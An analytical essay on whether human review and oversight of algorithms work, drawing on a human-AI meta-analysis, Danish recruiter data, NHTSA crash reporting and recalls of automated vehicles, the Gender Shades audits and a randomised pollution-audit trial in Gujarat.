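People who think human review is pointless often cite *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. Many experiments tested several conditions, so the meta-analysis pooled 370 separate results.

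The study used Hedges' g to compare tasks as different as diagnosing patients and spotting fake reviews. Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy on a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means a shortfall of about 2.3 points.

In the meta-analysis, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of them did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did much better than people alone (g = +0.64), so the meta-analysis does not show that human review is worse than having no AI. But someone who cared only about the score would have done better on average by using the stronger of the two alone.

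Two tasks from one of the experiments show how this happens. Participants came from the same pool, and the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Accuracy | Fake hotel reviews | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| People with the AI's advice | 69% | 90% |
| Combination against the better of the two | 4 points lower | 9 points higher |
| Combination against people alone | 14 points higher | 9 points higher |
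| Combination against the AI alone | 4 points lower | 17 points higher |

In the hotel column, a review rule does harm if the AI would otherwise have decided alone, because the reviewers lowered the success rate from 73% to 69%. In the bird column, they raised it from 73% to 90%.

Across all the experiments, when people alone were better than the AI alone, the two together beat both (g = +0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine, and the table is consistent with this. They found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanations or confidence level, and no significant difference between types of participant, so replacing laypeople with experts would not obviously fix the problem.

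This condition is awkward for lawmakers. If an agency has bought software because it predicts better than the agency's staff, having the staff review its predictions will probably make them less accurate. Review is most useful when the software is poor, but Green would say the agency should then fix the software or stop using it.

The meta-analysis does not support the inference that *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) draws from the same results, that better AI models may lead to poorer outcomes. The loss is only relative to the AI alone. Where the AI was stronger than the person, people who used it still outperformed unaided people by g = +0.74, more than the average gain.

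These numbers may not apply directly to courts and banks. Results varied enormously between experiments, and most of the variation remains unexplained. Researchers chose the tasks, mostly decisions from a fixed list of options, which may not resemble the way offices use AI. The AI systems date from 2023 or earlier, and people outperform newer ones on fewer tasks. The scores measure accuracy, error and quality, but a rule such as Article 22 also protects a person's chance to explain herself to somebody who can change the outcome, which might justify a small loss of accuracy.

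### What makes reviewers better

Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis gave people little chance to learn. A typical one lasted a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only 10 whose experiments gave participants the correct answer after each case.

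Compared with the same baseline, the better of the person and the AI, the estimated g was +0.12 with this feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a gap between them is tentative. The gap was larger when participants also saw the AI's explanations, with a g of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. A plausible reason is that explanations only help people who can find out whether they were right to trust the AI.

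Berger and colleagues say that this is a correlation. None of the 74 papers compared the same task with and without feedback, and the figure for explanations with feedback rests on only 24 of the 370 results. Feedback is also harder to give outside a laboratory. A loan officer eventually learns whether the borrowers she accepted repaid, but she never learns whether those she refused would have, so her records don't show how many good applicants she turned away.

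Other remedies have some support. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés for 16 occupations with a simulated AI that preferred candidates by race. The bias fell by only 13% when participants started with an implicit association test, which is meant to detect prejudices people don't know they have, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

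The reviewer's position in the organisation probably matters as well. The European Data Protection Supervisor polices the EU institutions' use of personal data. Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the supervisor's advice, lists the authority to override a decision, access to the relevant information and freedom from fear of repercussions as conditions for effective oversight. Formal authority alone may not be enough. The professionals interviewed by the Commission's researchers saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines.

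### Recruiters in Denmark

The senior author of the résumé study, Aylin Caliskan, told HCAMag that real hiring data are almost impossible to get. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed such data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, covering 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 an AI has offered them a list of 100 candidates before they start, and they can check the list or skip it.

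Their measure is close to New York's impact ratio, but always divides women's selection rate by men's. The table gives averages over the 27 months. The AI's row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top recommendations for the vacancies where recruiters checked the list.

| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The AI's top recommendations, with no review | 0.71 |
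| People whom recruiters contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| People whom recruiters found by searching after they had checked the list | 0.88 |
| Everyone whom recruiters contacted after checking the list | 0.85 |
| Everyone whom recruiters contacted after skipping the list | 0.81 |

The first two rows test the futility objection by comparing an AI alone with the same AI plus a reviewer. Review closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the AI's list and parity, even though Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs and gender from recruiters. Attention may explain part of the improvement. Among the AI's candidates, the ratio was 0.65 for those recruiters only saw, 0.74 for those whose details they opened and 0.79 for those they contacted.

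The last two rows suggest that checking the AI's list made recruiters fairer than they would have been without it, but this is less clear. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at the list, often based on how hard the job seemed and which industry it was in, so the vacancies they checked may have been ones where women were easier to find. This does not affect the first two rows, which both cover the same 37,070 vacancies, but they describe only vacancies where recruiters thought the list worth checking.

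The ratio has limits too. It compares women and men across the whole database rather than equally qualified candidates for one job, so part of the gap reflects the kinds of vacancy that Jobindex fills. The researchers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, though the results were similar when they used only candidates who had stated it. Kaya works for Jobindex. The company doesn't know who was hired, but candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the list was more balanced, so there is no sign that recruiters made the lists fairer by choosing worse matches.

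The Danish figures are strong evidence that reviewers can sometimes correct an algorithm, but they don't show that a legal duty to review would produce the same result. Jobindex's recruiters do this work all day, carry final responsibility for the list and normally contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy, whereas an official may have only two minutes to approve a benefits decision.

### Does review make bad systems acceptable?

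Green supports his backfire claim with cases. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court accepted that the tool had flaws, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a list of the concerns about it. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, and answered critics by calling the algorithm a mere "second opinion".

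Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The vendors and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

The Wisconsin ruling is the best of these examples, because the court made human discretion a condition of using the tool. Green cannot show that the judges would otherwise have banned COMPAS, and the court also held that the defendant would have received the same sentence without the score. The Detroit case is good evidence that managers can shift blame onto reviewers, but Green does not show that the city adopted the system because of a promise of human review.

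A direct test would have to measure whether human review makes officials more likely to approve flawed systems. Researchers could describe the same flawed system to several hundred officials, tell a random half that a person checks each decision, and compare how many in each half would buy it. They could also compare how many flawed systems agencies adopt in places that do and don't require human review. Green offers neither kind of evidence.

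Wilson, Swana and colleagues, who liken vague claims of human oversight to greenwashing, also offer no test of their argument, but they identify a concrete incentive for such claims. The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a person played a role, so a company could have gained by claiming a human in the loop without saying what that human did. New York's exemption from bias audits creates a similar incentive.

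Even if the promise of review persuades agencies to adopt more algorithms, this is harmful only if decisions get worse. The meta-analysis suggests that accuracy usually improves when people get an AI's advice. The Commission's experiment suggests that a biased AI can introduce discrimination. Green's claim is therefore most convincing for systems with a known bias, which are also the systems most likely to need a reassuring promise of review.

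### Proof before use

Green wants to move the main check from the official who uses the algorithm to the agency that chooses it, an approach he calls "institutional oversight". He does not want to remove human reviewers and let algorithms run alone. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why it should use one at all. Green would ban some uses, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would consider how much the decision depends on individual judgement and how reliable the algorithm has proved in tests. If a decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is unreliable, people would decide without it.

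Under Green's proposal, an agency that plans to have staff review an algorithm's output would also need evidence that they can do so. Green suggests starting with quick experiments on members of the public, then running laboratory tests with the officials who will use the system. The agency would keep monitoring the system afterwards, checking, for example, whether officials override the algorithm more often for one racial group. Until the agency has shown that the review works, everyone should assume that it does not. The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments cannot use until the City Council has discussed it in public and approved it.

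The European Data Protection Supervisor has moved towards the same standard, calling human oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which an agency can measure (EDPS, 2025). *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* also calls for continuous checks on whether human control works, and warns that without them human control could make things worse for the people affected.

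Green has no evidence that agencies which follow his proposal make better decisions, and he concedes that getting the public to take part in such choices remains an open problem. An agency that wins approval would also gain the kind of legitimacy that worries him, though it would have to show some results first. The tests would cost money, so critics could object that they are a burden, especially for a small town. The Joint Research Centre took about ten weeks to recruit and test its 1,411 professionals, so a national agency could manage something similar before signing a large contract. For a system already in use, existing records may be enough to start with. Kaya and Bogers made their comparison from the logs of Jobindex's own software.

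## Crash reporting and recalls of automated vehicles

Green wants agencies to keep monitoring an algorithm after they start using it. Companies that make automated vehicles in the United States already face a version of that duty. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, has required them to report certain crashes. If a report leads to the discovery of a safety defect, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles and fix them, which for automated driving usually means changing the software. Crash reports can therefore be traced to changes in systems on the road, whereas New York's audits could find a problem without anyone having to fix it.

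### Who must report, and how quickly

The agency's Standing General Order covers two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems, such as the software in Waymo's driverless taxis, do all the driving, at least in some conditions. Level 2 driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steer and control the speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout. The order binds only the carmakers, software developers and fleet operators that NHTSA names. NHTSA put their number at 106 in May 2026 in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice in which it also answers its critics.

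NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, defines a crash broadly. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it, so a crash in which the driver turned Autopilot off ten seconds before hitting a cyclist still counts. A crash also counts if the automated vehicle hit nothing but its sudden braking allegedly contributed to someone else's collision. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not confirmed the facts.

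NHTSA has revised its crash-reporting order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) replaced the original after about six weeks. The second revision added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes in response to industry concerns, according to Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023). Early in the second Trump administration, some people speculated that the agency would repeal the order. The third revision kept its basic structure but significantly eased reporting, according to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

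| Type of crash | Rules from May 2023 | Rules since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Report in one day, update in ten | Report in five days |
| An airbag deploys, with none of the above | Report in five days | Report in five days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle, with none of the above | Report in five days | Report in five days for automated driving, no report for driver assistance |
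| Lesser damage, automated driving only | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone |
| No crashes that month | Monthly report confirming this | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. New York's fines for missing bias audits are far smaller.

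Before 2021, NHTSA relied on a general early-warning system. *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, the agency's 2026 filing justifying the order, describes the gaps in that system. Manufacturers reported once a quarter, didn't identify vehicles with automated driving, and could leave out a death if nobody had claimed that a defect caused it. Now the agency's defect investigators can read about a serious crash within days. They compare the report with complaints, police records and news stories, ask the company for more information, and may open a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a formal investigation. A manufacturer can file a recall at any point.

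### Cruise and the crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software then mistook the collision for a side impact and made the car pull over out of traffic. The car dragged her about 20 feet.

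Cruise spoke to NHTSA the next morning and filed its report on time that afternoon. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees described the crash on the morning video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical difficulties kept the part with the dragging from playing. The written report left out the dragging as well, although Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day. A second report, on 11 October, also omitted the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the settlement the agency and Cruise signed in September 2024, Cruise first described the dragging in a crash report on 3 November.

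The federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Cruise on 16 October. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permits that let Cruise run cars without a driver. The grounds listed in California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) included that the cars were unsafe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with a safety driver on board. It stopped its entire driverless fleet on 26 October.

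The department's letter to Cruise is evidence that overlapping regulators can be useful. The Drive's *California suspends Cruise robotaxi operations over risk to public safety* reports that, according to the letter, Cruise did not give state investigators all the footage at first, and the department obtained the rest only after another government agency told it that the car had moved again. Two California agencies also have overlapping powers over these cars, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). A single agency relying on Cruise's account would have taken longer to learn what happened, though opponents of regulation usually treat such overlap as purely a burden.

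On 7 November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The update changed how the software detects a collision and chooses what to do next, so that in the same circumstances the car would have stayed where it was. Cruise installed the update in its supervised test cars and promised to install it in its driverless cars before they returned to the road.

A year later, Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty under the settlement with NHTSA. The settlement also required Cruise to report regularly on its software updates, traffic violations and miles driven in each postal district. Cruise had reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. In November 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The prosecutors suspended the charge for three years on condition that Cruise cooperated and set up a safety compliance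 programme.

Mandatory reporting contributed to this outcome, but so did other sources. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary, attributes the investigation to two crash reports under the order and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Investigators then analysed 2,759 incident reports that Cruise had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. There were five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries, and in all five the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case because of the recall and because no Cruise software was still driving on public roads. However, the recall dealt only with what the cars did after a collision, whereas the agency had opened the case to find out whether they were cautious enough around pedestrians.

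Cruise began its own inquiry at once and might have fixed the software without being ordered to. But a company can fix a fault quietly, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. Crash reporting rules required Cruise to describe the crash to a regulator, and its false description was itself an offence.

### Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas using driver assistance had hit parked emergency vehicles. The agency was concerned more about Autopilot doing too little to keep drivers attentive than about software errors. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, though it disagreed with the agency's analysis. It sent the cars a software update that made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed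 to pay attention.

In April 2024 the agency closed that investigation and opened a new one into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the update had crashed, and some of the changes were optional or easy for drivers to reverse. These findings weaken the claim that the recall solved the problem, but they don't show that it was futile. Suppose cars using Autopilot had 40 serious crashes per billion miles before the update and 30 after it. The recall would have prevented a quarter of the crashes, but the agency would still receive 30 reports for every billion miles. To tell a partial success from a failure, investigators need to know how many miles drivers covered with Autopilot on, before and after the update.

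In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance product, sold as Full Self-Driving. The agency had received reports of four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Arizona (Krisher, 2024, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*, Associated Press).

### Waymo's gates and school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, recalled the software in about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025 because they could drive into chains, gates and similar barriers, and had done so in a series of low-speed collisions. Waymo had already updated the fleet by the time it filed the recall. Cruise had also fixed its vehicles before filing a recall in 2023, which covered 300 vehicles that could misjudge the movement of buses and tractor trailers. NHTSA (2023) records that Cruise completed the repairs on 25 March and reported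 the recall on 4 April. A later Cruise recall dealt with unexpected braking when other road users were following closely, again through new software.

When a developer owns its fleet and can update it remotely, a recall may be mainly a public record of a repair. It can still matter, because the record lists the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy, and later crashes can prove it wrong. A critic could reasonably call the filing a formality when the company would have made the repair anyway.

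In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some had driven past stopped school buses in Atlanta and in Austin, Texas. American drivers must normally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Waymo had changed its software in November, but Austin's school district reported further violations after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, opened its own inquiry.

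These cars had passed the buses without hitting anyone, so the order did not require a report. NHTSA learned of the problem from the news, and the school district had cameras on its buses. Reporting that starts with a crash is clearly limited, since the most useful warning comes before the first child is hurt. In 2026 commenters asked NHTSA to collect reports of near misses too. It refused because this would increase the burden on companies, and noted that it also uses complaints and media reports. Lawmakers who want incident reports from frontier-model developers must also decide whether to require reports of events that almost caused harm.

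### Did the repairs prevent crashes?

The software changes are well documented, but their effect on crashes is much harder to establish. Cruise never resumed driverless service with the repaired software. Even if it had, the defect was too rare to show quickly whether the repair worked. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

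Suppose the true rate was one such collision in 10 million miles. If the fault were still there, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles before the chance of seeing no collision fell to 5%. At 100 miles a day each, the 950 cars would take about ten months to drive that far. If the rate was one in 100 million miles, they would need more than eight years. A regulator can't wait that long, so it has to rely on simulations and on replaying the original crash, which is how Cruise tested its repair.

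The order's data are poorly suited to counting even the more common crashes, which should be easier to count. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, also warns that some manufacturers learn of crashes automatically, through data their cars send back, while others may know only if an owner tells them. The invented figures below show how this can distort a comparison.

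| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes that happened | 100 | 100 |
| Crashes the company learned of and reported | 95 | 30 |
| Miles driven | 50 million | 10 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 1.9 | 3 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 10 |

Company A files more than three times as many reports, but company B's vehicles crash five times as often per mile. Dividing the reports by miles puts the companies in the right order, but still hides most of the difference. The raw data have other flaws. Companies have sometimes labelled driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse, and two companies may report the same crash. Companies can also ask the agency to keep their description of a crash confidential. Because the 2025 amendment ended the reporting requirement for many minor crashes, a fall in the count after June 2025 is not evidence that the roads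 became safer.

The agency knows this but declined in 2026 to collect mileage. It calls the order an early-warning mechanism and says that it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is sensible if the aim is to spot defects, but without mileage the public cannot judge whether one company's cars are safer than another's, or safer than they were a year earlier. The Cruise settlement shows that a company running its own fleet can report its mileage. Reporting mileage for privately owned cars would be harder, because the company would need to know when each owner had the system on.

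Requiring companies to report the crashes they know about also creates a bad incentive. A carmaker whose vehicles send back less information will have fewer crashes to report and may look safer. The order could plausibly backfire this way, although there is no evidence that a manufacturer has switched off data collection for this reason. Deadlines that start when the company learns of a crash are also hard to enforce. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla for reporting some crashes months after they happened, which Tesla blamed on a problem with its data collection.

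Comparisons that don't depend on the order can fill some of the gaps. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with claims against human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Claims come from the people who suffered the loss, so a company can't lower the count by describing a crash selectively. But Waymo helped write the study and supplied the mileage. The comparison also doesn't show how much safer, if at all, reporting and recalls made Waymo's cars, because its engineers had strong reasons to reduce crashes anyway.

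### What reporting costs

The burden objection had some merit before 2025. Companies complained that the one-day deadline forced them to keep staff available at weekends and on holidays, and that hurried reports were more likely to contain errors. NHTSA eventually agreed that the deadline wasn't worth the burden, because its own staff often didn't follow up for several days and most companies phoned or wrote immediately about the most noteworthy crashes. It also found that duplicate reports of one crash from a carmaker, a software developer and a fleet operator had little value and sometimes caused confusion. Since 2025 only one of these companies has had to report a crash, unless another has materially different information.

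NHTSA now estimates that complying with the order takes 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. The agency assumes two hours for each of 9,574 reports and updates, and puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $250 per report and $22,000 per company on average. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade group, was among those that disputed the burden estimates. NHTSA kept its figures, replying that many reports are simple.

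The cost of reporting is small enough that a modest benefit would justify it, even if the estimate is far too low. At the $10 million per life that Sunstein assumes, a cost of $2.4 million a year is worth paying if the reports prevent one death every four years. If each report takes 20 hours instead of two, they would have to prevent two or three deaths a year. Nobody has shown that they do, and these sums leave out the agency's own costs and the price of the recalls.

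Some duplication remains because some states have their own reporting requirements, which NHTSA admits can overlap with the federal ones. NHTSA wants federal rules to replace what it calls an onerous patchwork, and encourages states to align theirs in the meantime. It also plans to turn its reporting order, which otherwise expires in 2028, into a permanent regulation. A single reporting form would save companies work without loss, but the Cruise case is a reason for caution about replacing state rules, because California used its power to suspend the company's permit, which NHTSA could not have done under its reporting order.

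### Cruise's exit

Cruise was one of the leading American robotaxi companies, and GM stopped funding its taxi business within 14 months of the crash. An opponent of oversight could argue that regulators removed a competitor and left the market to Waymo. The timing is consistent with that argument, and the suspension clearly damaged Cruise. Krisher reports that after the crash GM scaled back its spending, and Cruise replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its workforce.

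In its announcement of 10 December 2024, GM (2024) instead blamed the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market. A company has little reason to blame its own misconduct, so GM's statement can't settle the question, but the accounts support its explanation. Since GM bought control in 2016, Cruise had run up more than $10 billion in operating losses on less than $500 million in revenue. GM expected the restructuring to save over $1 billion a year, so the $2 million in fines equalled less than one day of those savings. Ford had closed its own driverless venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without a comparable suspension, because it did not expect the venture to make a profit for years.

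The suspension most likely brought forward a decision that Cruise's losses had already made probable. It is impossible to say by how much, because we cannot observe what would have happened if Cruise had had the same losses but kept its permits. The suspension also followed from what Cruise's car did and what Cruise told regulators, so even if it reduced competition, the cause was enforcement against one company's conduct rather than a burden on all small companies.

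The reporting duty itself doesn't favour large companies much. Most of its cost rises with the number of crashes, so a company with 20 cars will normally file far fewer reports than one with 2,000. The main exception was round-the-clock staffing for the one-day deadline, since a small company needed someone on call however rarely its cars crashed. The 2025 amendment removed that need. NHTSA expects to add about four companies a year to its list, while others drop off through closures and mergers. When GM withdrew, Waymo and Aurora were moving ahead under the same reporting order. Waymo had just opened its service to the public in Los Angeles and was planning to enter Miami, Atlanta and Austin, and Aurora was preparing to run driverless trucks in Texas.

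## Audits and inspections whose effects were measured

NHTSA's reporting order applies to every company on the agency's list, so nobody can compare carmakers that must report crashes with similar ones that don't have to. Researchers had comparison groups for three other kinds of oversight. In one study, they publicly named companies whose face-analysis software made far more mistakes with some people than others, then tested companies they had not named. Lotteries decided which factories in the Indian state of Gujarat could keep choosing their own pollution auditors and which California workplaces received a safety inspection. Only the face-analysis study is about AI, and its comparison is the weakest.

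### Naming the makers of face-analysis software

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. The products classified photographs of faces as male or female, and other companies could build them into their own apps. The test photographs showed members of parliament, 45% of them women and 46% of them darker-skinned. Some of the standard test sets then in use were about 95% lighter-skinned, so a product could score well on them and still misclassify most darker-skinned women.

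Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results of their audit, Gender Shades, to the companies in December 2017 without naming any of them in the paper, and published the names in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same three companies and added Amazon and Kairos, a small company. The table shows each product's overall error rate and the gap, in percentage points, between the groups it misclassified most and least often. In 2018 those groups were darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men for all five products.

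| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

The named companies improved a great deal, and the others performed about as well as the named companies had a year earlier. But the table has no 2017 results for Kairos and Amazon, so it can't show whether they improved too. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points in 2017, it would have shrunk by almost 19 points without any audit, about as much as IBM's and Microsoft's did. Kairos and Amazon were also not a random sample. The researchers picked Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit, and Amazon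 because it was promoting its face recognition to the police.

The companies' behaviour is better evidence that the audit caused the repairs. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii took about 190. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped to name several rivals at once, because each would worry about being the one that had not fixed the problem.

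Neither audit recorded what the repairs cost the companies. Some of the burden fell on other people. IBM collected photographs from the website Flickr to make its face recognition training data more varied, without giving the site's users a chance to consent.

The companies' software could also appear better than it was. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The researchers measured 17%. They had kept their photographs private between the two audits, but the first paper contained enough detail for a company to assemble a similar set and tune its software to it.

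The repairs were also narrow, because guessing a person's gender is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency, tested 189 algorithms, most of those on the market, on matching photographs. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, and African American women often had the highest rate. The publicity around Gender Shades had therefore not solved the wider problem within a year and a half, though the tests are no guide to current products because the software is now at least seven years old.

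In June 2020, during protests against racism in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon stopped police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Campaigners and senators had earlier cited Gender Shades, but the protests make it impossible to say how much the audit contributed to these decisions.

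### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Unlike the companies in Gender Shades, most audited companies have a say in who tests them. New York employers, for example, choose and pay the auditors who check their hiring software for bias. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested what happens when companies lose that choice.

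Since 1996 the most polluting plants in Gujarat have had to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules were strict on paper. The Board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

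Auditors had financial reasons not to do this work properly. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors who took every sample would have lost money, so many evidently did not. Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors known to be lenient would get more work. Once a plant and its auditor had agreed on a result, paying a laboratory was a waste of money. The Board assumed that the reports were unreliable and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board never followed them up. The court refused, but the objection that the audits were futile was fair.

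Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board on a two-year trial, covering 2009 and 2010, at 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common fund instead of a fee from the plant.
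- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of the plants that were under the old rules. The airborne particle results show how the auditors had been cheating. The table gives the share of readings just inside the legal limit, between 75% and 100% of it.

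| Who took the reading | Plants that chose their auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor | 73% | 39% |
| The engineers who checked | 19% | 14% |

At plants that chose their auditor, 7% of the auditors' readings were over the limit, compared with 59% of the engineers'. Auditors had been inventing figures low enough to pass but high enough not to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that to about 5%, although the table shows that some invention continued.

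Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, where someone else paid them and checked their work. This makes it unlikely that the new system just attracted more honest firms.

### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured the plants' pollution directly. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. One of the measures was biochemical oxygen demand, which is how much oxygen the waste uses up in a river. Plants that discharged their wastewater without further treatment averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which would be a real improvement for the river but would still leave the average plant far over the limit.

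Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the Board's penalties, which gave only the heaviest polluters much reason to fear an accurate report. The Board threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit by less than 50%, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was above ten times the limit. The size of the estimated effect depends on a few very high readings at plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme values, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good grounds for thinking the readings were genuine.

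The estimated extra cost was about $1,300 per plant, including the auditors' work, the repeat checks and new equipment. The estimated benefit of cleaner air and water was about $7,300 per plant. Both figures are tentative. The cost excludes what plants spent on running their equipment, which would have had to reach $6,000 per plant to cancel the gain. Even so, the burden objection is weak here, since the old audits cost less but produced almost nothing of value.

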